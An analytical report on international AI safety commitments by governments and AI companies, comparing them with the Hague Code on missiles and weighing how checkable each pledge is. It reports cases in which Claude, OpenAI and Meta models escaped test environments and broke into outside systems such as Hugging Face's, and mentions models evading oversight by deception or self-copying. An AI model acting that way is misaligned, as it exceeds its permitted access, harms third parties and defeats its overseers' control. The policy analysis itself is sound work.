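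The Code cannot have caused this, because the United States and South Korea made their deal in 2001, a year before the Code opened. The case shows that Washington already regarded cruise missiles as the lesser problem. It also shows how a gap in a rule can redirect an arms programme. North Korea's nuclear test gave South Korea a reason to want longer-range weapons, and the deal made cruise missiles the easier way to get them.

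The timing of other cases also fits Gormley's argument poorly. Iran secretly obtained at least six Russian-made cruise missiles from Ukraine in 2001. Taiwan first tested its own land-attack missile in 2004, and Pakistan followed in August 2005. Such weapons normally take years to develop, so both projects probably began before the Code existed.

India's position in its talks with Pakistan also seems to reflect self-interest more than a weak norm. Pakistan wanted the two countries' launch notification agreement to cover cruise missiles. India, which was then the only one to have tested such a missile, refused. Pakistan carried out its first test barely a week after the two sides reached a tentative agreement. By April 2006, after a second Pakistani test, India was showing interest in including cruise missiles. The Code had not changed in the meantime, but India now faced Pakistani cruise missiles.

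Cruise missiles also had military advantages. In the 2003 Iraq war, American-led missile defences performed well against ballistic missiles but failed to stop a handful of crude cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are cheaper than ballistic missiles, and a buyer can use both kinds together to overwhelm a defence. Gormley himself describes these advantages, which would have attracted governments whatever the Code covered.

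The same attractions help explain why the Code's founders left cruise missiles out. Maitre and Héau write that many states would have refused to share information about weapons they regularly use in battle. Gormley thinks that the United States and other manufacturers may also have wanted to remain free to sell cruise missiles to allies, as the United States had done when it supplied Tomahawks to Britain. He objects that the Code would not have prevented such sales, since it asks only for restraint. On either account, governments left cruise missiles out because they already valued them, so the omission probably reflected the acceptance of these weapons more than it caused it.

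The best evidence for Gormley's view comes from the Indian press, which assumed that India could get Russian technology for a longer-range BrahMos because cruise missiles attracted less scrutiny than ballistic ones. This suggests that some observers saw a difference in standards. But cruise missiles spread even though the export regime had formally covered them since 1987, so including them in the much weaker Code would probably not have stopped their spread either. It could, however, have given neighbours advance notice of cruise missile tests.

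A commission chaired by Hans Blix, the former UN weapons inspector, unanimously recommended in 2006 that subscribers extend the Code to cruise missiles and drones. Sokov made a similar proposal in 2019 but warned that reopening the Code could break it. He expected too many countries to oppose a change limited to one subject, and thought Russia would resist further steps while neighbours with missiles, such as China and North Korea, stayed outside it. In 2026 the Code still covered only ballistic missiles and space rockets.

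## What have governments promised each other about advanced AI?

Governments have mostly promised one another to study advanced AI and keep talking about it. Some have also promised to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. Few of these promises name an action that an outsider could check, and none limits what a country or its companies may build. In this respect they are closer to the Hague Code's pledge of restraint than to its rules on launch notices.

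### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on such risks. Because of the words "as appropriate", a government could do nothing and still claim to have kept its promise. The declaration gave a date only for the next meeting, which the signatories hoped to hold in 2024.

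At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail. They described two severe dangers: a model that helps terrorists or other private groups make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. The full text is in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

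This is the most demanding promise in any of the four summit texts, but it is still soft. Press reports made it sound firmer. The Independent reported that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold, and the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* referred to setting "red lines". China took part in the talks but did not sign.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. Officials may have drafted proposals in private, which would satisfy the Seoul wording, but the signatories' statement only noted the earlier voluntary commitments and dealt mostly with access, jobs and energy use. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61.

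The United States and Britain refused to sign the international AI declaration at the Paris summit, apparently for different reasons. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and a spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity. US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as GZERO Media reported.

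Both countries and China returned to endorse the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and Russia endorsed it too. Governments had little reason to refuse, because in the text they "take note of" or "recognize" a series of initiatives, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The text contains no mention of frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of human control. Even so, some participants did not endorse it. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit.

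| Summit | Who signed | Notable absentees | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | Whether they met again in 2024 (they did) |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Whether they produced proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit (the Paris statement has none) |
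| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries and two regional bodies, on the Canadian list | United States, Britain | Whether a UN scientific panel on AI started work (it first met in July 2026) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations, after late additions | None among the leading AI powers | Nothing specific |

### Institutes, a report and few laws

The best evidence that governments have followed through is a set of new institutions. After Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models and do research. It also said that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. By early 2025, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had similar institutes, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

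The summits did not cause all of these institutes to be created. Britain's grew out of a task force on frontier AI that it had set up months before Bletchley, and the United States announced its own during that summit. The later institutes are better evidence of an effect, because their governments had seen the first two and had promised in Seoul to support such bodies. South Korea, the host, pledged to create one, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

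The Seoul signatories also wanted a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members, and some members have since tested models together. Informal promises work well for coordination problems such as joint testing.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the clearest success of the AI summits. Governments at the Seoul summit expected the final version before the Paris summit, and it appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. A second edition followed in February 2026. The summits commissioned the report, and it probably would not exist in this form without them. Nobody has shown that it made any model safer, though that is a high standard for a report.

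Some of this momentum then faded. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that within two years of Bletchley the British and American institutes had new names and the summit had become a meeting about "AI Action", which many attendees compared to a trade show. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names are weak evidence of retreat, since both bodies still test frontier models, but they show that neither government wanted "safety" in its institute's name.

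Legislation has been slower. At Bletchley, governments said they would build "risk-based policies" at home. The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that it had not yet done so. The EU has a binding law, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any of the summits.

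The Trump administration seems to have responded more to a new danger than to any declaration. In mid-2026 it arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, though none of the summit texts included such a request. Chesterman attributes this to worries about cybersecurity, and notes that the scheme is voluntary and its tests are classified.

### Military AI

The summit texts do not cover military uses of AI. A note at the top of the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses and describes this as the earlier summits' approach too.

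Military AI has its own conference series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first conference, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the same month that support for the civil texts peaked. Neither the United States nor China signed.

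The United States also launched a Political Declaration in 2023, which more than fifty states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. It is more specific than the summit texts. Endorsing states are to check that new weapons are lawful, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Someone with access to a defence ministry could observe whether each of these is done, but outsiders can see only whether a government has published a policy.

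The UN has hosted talks since 2014 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Chesterman calls progress "halting, at best". Much of the delay comes from disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" would require.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required no change in American policy. A month earlier, Biden had signed a security memorandum forbidding the use of AI to get around the existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand such decisions to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

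China gave up slightly more, because it had resisted saying this in public. But no outsider can tell whether either side is keeping the promise, since checking would mean inspecting their most secret computer systems. The promise also covers only the final decision, so an AI system that wrongly reported an incoming attack could still lead a human to give the order to fire.

The steps agreed in September 2026 are easier to check. When Xi visited Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but a conversation between leaders is a poor substitute for regular meetings of officials who know the subject.

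It will be fairly easy to see whether the incident channel opens, but much harder to see whether either side uses it when something goes wrong. The published list of outcomes does not define an AI incident or set an opening date. A message also has to reach the people who need it, and Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch did not. Still, both countries would gain from a quick explanation of, say, a runaway cyberattack, so they have good reason to keep this promise. A week before the visit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about.

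The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting is much vaguer. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without describing any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both statements appear in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

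Bessent's statements could describe two different promises. He also said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.) A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule that covers only major actions would allow it if the strike were small enough.

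The difference matters because the US Department of Defense has not been keen on such limits. Earlier in 2026 it had a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked it not to use the Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Until the two governments explain what they agreed, neither can show that the other has broken the Shenzhen understanding. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking was clearer about what it prohibited, but it still failed within about three years.

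### Do the strongest AI powers promise least?

Chesterman observes that willingness to accept even non-binding commitments on autonomous weapons "tended to vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". The record mostly supports him. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a UN resolution that did little more than express concern about these weapons and request a report. Russia and India voted against it, and China, Israel and Türkiye abstained, but the United States voted in favour.

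The claim fits frontier AI less well. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 18 also appear on all three published lists for Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The ten that are missing from at least one list include the United States, China and Britain, as the claim would predict. But the other seven are Brazil, Ireland, Israel, Nigeria, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, none of which is home to a leading developer of frontier models. Ten countries drawn at random from the 28 would include both the United States and China 12 percent of the time.

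The content of the texts supports the claim even less. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, signed the Seoul statement on thresholds but refused to sign the less demanding Paris statement. The arrival of a new president between the two explains the change better than capacity does. Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but it objected that the text was too vague, so its refusal does not show that it was unwilling to commit.

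The claim is better supported in a narrower form, that countries with strong AI industries will sign almost anything that doesn't require them to give something up. They all signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and the two nuclear powers in Lima promised not to do something neither had planned to do. The position of countries without AI companies also complicates the comparison. Rwanda gives up little by signing a declaration on frontier AI, just as a country without missiles gives up little by subscribing to the Hague Code. A long list of such signatories would therefore be weak evidence of willingness to accept restraint.

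### Broad declarations as a first step

Supporters of broad declarations can point to human rights. Chesterman argues that these norms grew in the twentieth century partly because governments deliberately started with commitments that were "wider in participation than they were deep". International AI initiatives had room for much wider participation. The UN estimated in 2024 that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important ones, and that at least a hundred were party to none. Dozens of the states that had been party to none joined at New Delhi. At Bletchley, the United States and China had agreed about catastrophic risk from AI for the first time.

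It is also hard to write a precise rule when nobody knows how to measure the danger. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A binding threshold adopted in 2023 might have been based on the wrong measure, and governments would have struggled to change it. Abbott and Snidal recommend soft agreements in this situation.

Participation in the summits roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the commitments did not become stronger, and the subject shifted from catastrophic harm to access and economic growth. The one attempt at a stronger commitment, the Seoul plan for thresholds, was missing from the next summit's statement. The Hague Code's founders also expected a second step that never came. Human rights took decades to move from declaration to treaty, while AI companies release new models every few months.

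Governments have also been slow to make their promises binding elsewhere. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none had ratified it as of March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). The treaty will not bind any of them until enough have ratified it.

On balance, the argument that these commitments are a first step is right about Bletchley but unconvincing about what came later. The useful results came from small, specific tasks, such as commissioning a report and funding institutes, which a handful of governments could have agreed on without 80 others.

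Wider participation also does not solve the more basic problem that private companies decide what to build and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to bring their technology laws into line with human rights law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. A government can bind companies by passing a law. Where it has not, how carefully a developer tests a model and whether it holds one back depend largely on what the developer has promised.

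## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they done it?

AI companies have published evidence that they kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies broke the other promises or kept them without publishing evidence. Companies have since promised to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. None of these pledges lets a government inspect a company or punish it for a breach, but laws in California and the European Union have begun to grant such powers.

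### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments stayed in place.

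The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and with governments, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They promised to protect their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and pictures, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

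The July text applied only to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and the others then available. The promises would therefore never have applied to the models of a company that didn't catch up with the leaders. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, each taken word for word from the text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept each promise, which gave 480 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers answered all of them separately and agreed on 363. They disagreed on the other 117, partly because the White House had worded the commitments loosely, and the whole team settled those by discussion.

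The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent (25 of the 30 points) and Apple last with 13 percent (4 points). Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date of 31 December 2024, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

### Why silence scores zero

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own published documents showed that it had kept the promise. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the scores depended on what each company chose to publish. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it got no point.

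This may seem harsh, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, either, so the researchers could only have credited unpublished work by taking the companies' word for it.

The scores therefore measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company could score too low because it didn't disclose real work, or too high because its published documents were inaccurate. The researchers also gave companies credit for steps towards a commitment even when their other actions conflicted with it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

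A zero is stronger evidence against a company for some promises than for others. Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The others may have protected their weights without publishing the details, which companies have good reason to withhold. But they could probably have disclosed more, because for each of the three security promises at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

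A company has to advertise rewards for reporting flaws if it wants outsiders to look for them, so one with no published bounty very probably has none. The average score for bounties was 34 percent, and eight companies got zero. This is better evidence of broken promises than the lower score on weights. Silence also counts against a company on public reporting, because it promised to publish. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points for public reporting, which covered its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

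Some points were easy to earn. Every company received one for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Every company also got credit for joining a forum to share information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and pictures was 92 percent, but half the companies got full credit because they did not make models that produce either. These four points made up more than a third of the 11 that the data company Palantir received.

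Far fewer companies showed that they had kept the harder promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every type of risk listed in the commitments, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

### What the early signers' lead shows

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged about 45 percent. The gap is wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and the other companies. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged about 41 percent.

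These two comparisons largely measure the same thing, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signer, Inflection, scored 37 percent, which is below the September average. Inflection is only one company, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies do more. The July group also had only about two extra months to publish documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing business practices fit the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

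At most one point of the Forum members' lead of about ten comes from the scoring itself. Companies could earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most that earned it did so through the Forum. Membership may also have helped companies keep their promises, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But its members include the largest AI developers, which have more models to test and more staff to write about them, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of size.

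We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed what any company did, because nobody had scored the same companies before they signed. OpenAI, for example, had already asked outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such tests. King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with similar factories outside it, but the AI study had no such comparison group because every company in it had signed.

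The most plausible effect of the commitments is that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute did not exist when the two companies signed them in July 2023, so this was new behaviour, and it matched their promise to share information with government. They may have agreed for other reasons too, such as wanting a say in future rules. The other 14 companies had published no comparable arrangement.

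Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making such commitments, what they have done about each one. They especially want the reports to show whether a company did anything it would not have done otherwise. Outsiders would still be relying on the company's own account, but they would have a claim to check.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 contained a promise that was much easier to check. The 16 original signatories, and four companies that joined later, each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The frameworks were to set out what level of risk the companies would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

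*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. So at least eight had failed to keep a simple promise on time. The commitments probably affected some of the 12, because several had published no framework before the Seoul summit. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had one.

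A good framework links a warning sign to a response. If a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, for example, the framework might require the company to reach a stated level of security before releasing the model, and to stop work if it can't. An outsider can check whether the company followed this rule only if the framework defines the warning sign and the response clearly enough to test.

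Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from industries with long experience of managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
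|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which needs no scientific breakthrough. Any company can appoint an executive responsible for risk or ask its internal auditors to check that staff follow the framework. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in any detail. The lower ceiling for analysis is easier to excuse, since nobody yet knows how to estimate some of the risks reliably.

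Much of the wording was too vague to test. Most companies said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", the phrase governments had used at Bletchley. A company that promises only to consider a pause can release a dangerous model and still claim to have followed its framework. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure severity.

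These scores measure what companies promised, not what they did. A company could run excellent tests that its framework doesn't mention, or fail to run the ones it describes. Cohere came last here but scored 43 percent in the White House study, which used different criteria. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that advocates stronger risk management, and they based their criteria on a standard that some of them had helped to write. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

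Even so, the finding about vague language is convincing because readers can check it against the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping a company improve its own methods than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly explaining why.

### Government testing before release

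In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which companies can give US national security agencies early access to their most capable models for cyber operations. The order provides for a 30-day review, but companies can refuse it, and the government cannot approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration followed with a framework for these reviews in August but has not published it.

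This arrangement has an advantage over the 2023 commitments because people outside the company examine the model itself. They may know more about hacking than the developers do, and they can test the model before the public gets access. If they find a serious weakness, the company has an interest in fixing it.

But the public can't tell how well the reviews work. The tests are classified, so outsiders don't know which models the agencies examined, what they found or whether companies delayed releases as a result. A company can also take part, ignore the findings and release its model on schedule without breaking any promise. The secrecy may be sensible, since criminals could learn from a published report what the model can do. But the government could publish how many reviews took place and how often companies changed something because of them.

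### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, two early signers of the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

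The text is about a page long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
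- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these teams and make sure that the company acts on them

The last three layers concern governance, where most frameworks fall furthest short of the best existing practice. If companies carry them out, many will have to do something they had not promised before. The accord therefore seems to require more change than its length suggests, though some signatories may already have had unpublished arrangements of this kind.

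The companies also said they would work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unlike most AI pledges, this one concerns a result, and a victim might notice a break-in even if the company said nothing. But a company whose model hacked somebody could reply that it had only promised to try to prevent this.

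Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that he announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as if the work were finished.

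The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

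| By the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check compliance |

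The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. By early January, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and its published plan. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, before any audit had begun, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last item is weaker still, because companies need only aim to hold a meeting.

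The value of an audit depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. Each company is to hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. The reports go to a committee of the company's board. Directors who read that a control has failed will find it harder to claim ignorance later, which could matter a great deal inside the company. But reporting to the board does not help customers, or rival companies that want to know whether the others are keeping their commitments.

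Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. "Only" goes too far, because audits also reduce risk when companies repair the faults they find. But Pascal is right that nothing in the accord changes the companies' reasons to hurry. They face no announced penalty for a poor audit, and they could lose customers if they release late.

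LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The Next Web's report more accurately calls them voluntary. The government could still put informal pressure on a company, since it buys AI systems and Trump has said he may set up a ten-member board to police the safety of AI tools.

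### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed ten principles on the responsible development of AI. They had begun negotiating two months earlier, after King Charles III invited them to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

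The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse writes that other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment, and that it is unclear whether the text binds anybody. The king has no power to regulate AI, so this is closer to a promise to the public than to a government.

The principles add little guidance on conduct to what the same companies had already promised. They call for honest models under human control, which a developer could hardly oppose in public. Employees who object to a decision might still find the pledge useful, because they could quote it to their managers, much as Soviet dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act.

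The pledges differ most in who checks them. Only the June order gives government experts a part in testing, and only the Joint Commitment provides for a paid outside auditor.

| Pledge | Who checks | What becomes public | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No official body, but researchers have scored public evidence | Reports on models' abilities and limits | No set penalty |
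| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No official body, but researchers have scored the frameworks | Each company's safety framework | No penalty under the pledge itself |
| Review under the June 2026 order | National security agencies, if the company agrees | Neither the August framework nor the test results | The government cannot block a release |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | A plan for safety controls | No announced penalty |
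| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No known arrangement | The principles | Unclear |

### Pledges that became legal duties

California has turned the central Seoul promise into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

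The law also covers the security of model weights, the weakest area in the White House study. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights and publish its reasons for any material change to its framework. Companies can no longer keep quiet on these subjects, as many did in 2024.

But California's law gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer writes that two outside teams will test every new model, then releases one that only one team has tested. It has violated its framework and could face a fine. If it had written that it "may consider" outside testing, it could have skipped both tests without breaking its promise. A legal duty to keep promises works best if the law also sets a minimum for what they must contain, and California's requirements leave companies a lot of choice.

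The $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least 30,000 times as much, $30 billion, in September 2026. Publicity and legal costs may deter a company more than the fine.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties correspond to several of the White House commitments, including those on red-teaming, information sharing and model weights. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches them up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

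A provider can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories have to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, so a few vague sentences aren't enough. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign are still subject to the Act, as Meta was after it refused in 2025. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, applied only to companies that signed them.

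The voluntary pledges deserve only part of the credit for this, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the first White House commitments. The pledges had more influence on the form of the later rules. Companies had developed the safety framework to organise their own promises, and 16 of them had endorsed the idea at the time of the Seoul summit, before California and the drafters of the EU Code used it. Lawmakers could point to published examples when a company said the requirement was impossible to meet.

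Laws may also affect disputes that lawmakers did not foresee. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over an incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely mainly on a Californian law against computer fraud. According to Duball, they also cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying that the system acted autonomously.

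The Joint Commitment commits its six signatories to hiring an outside auditor by 31 December, which the 2025 Californian law does not require. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety. For now, a signatory that misses the deadline would break its promise to the White House but would not violate federal law.

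## What happens to AI companies' safety promises when keeping them is costly?

AI companies have sometimes made real sacrifices for safety, but they have weakened or dropped promises that would have made them stop while their rivals continued. The best-known example is Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training later that year, but each pause followed a security failure.

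### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards at each higher level of model capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

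The policy seems to have changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons to comply with the policy. It also says it switched on a stricter level of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not tell from its tests whether its models had crossed the threshold. This is the company's own account, but it is specific. Anthropic also says it could meet this level "at reasonable costs", so the episode does not show what it would have done if the safeguards had been very expensive.

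Anthropic had already loosened some of the rules. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, and it stopped specifying in advance which tests a model had to pass. It kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In return, it promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but it does not treat these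 goals as firm commitments.

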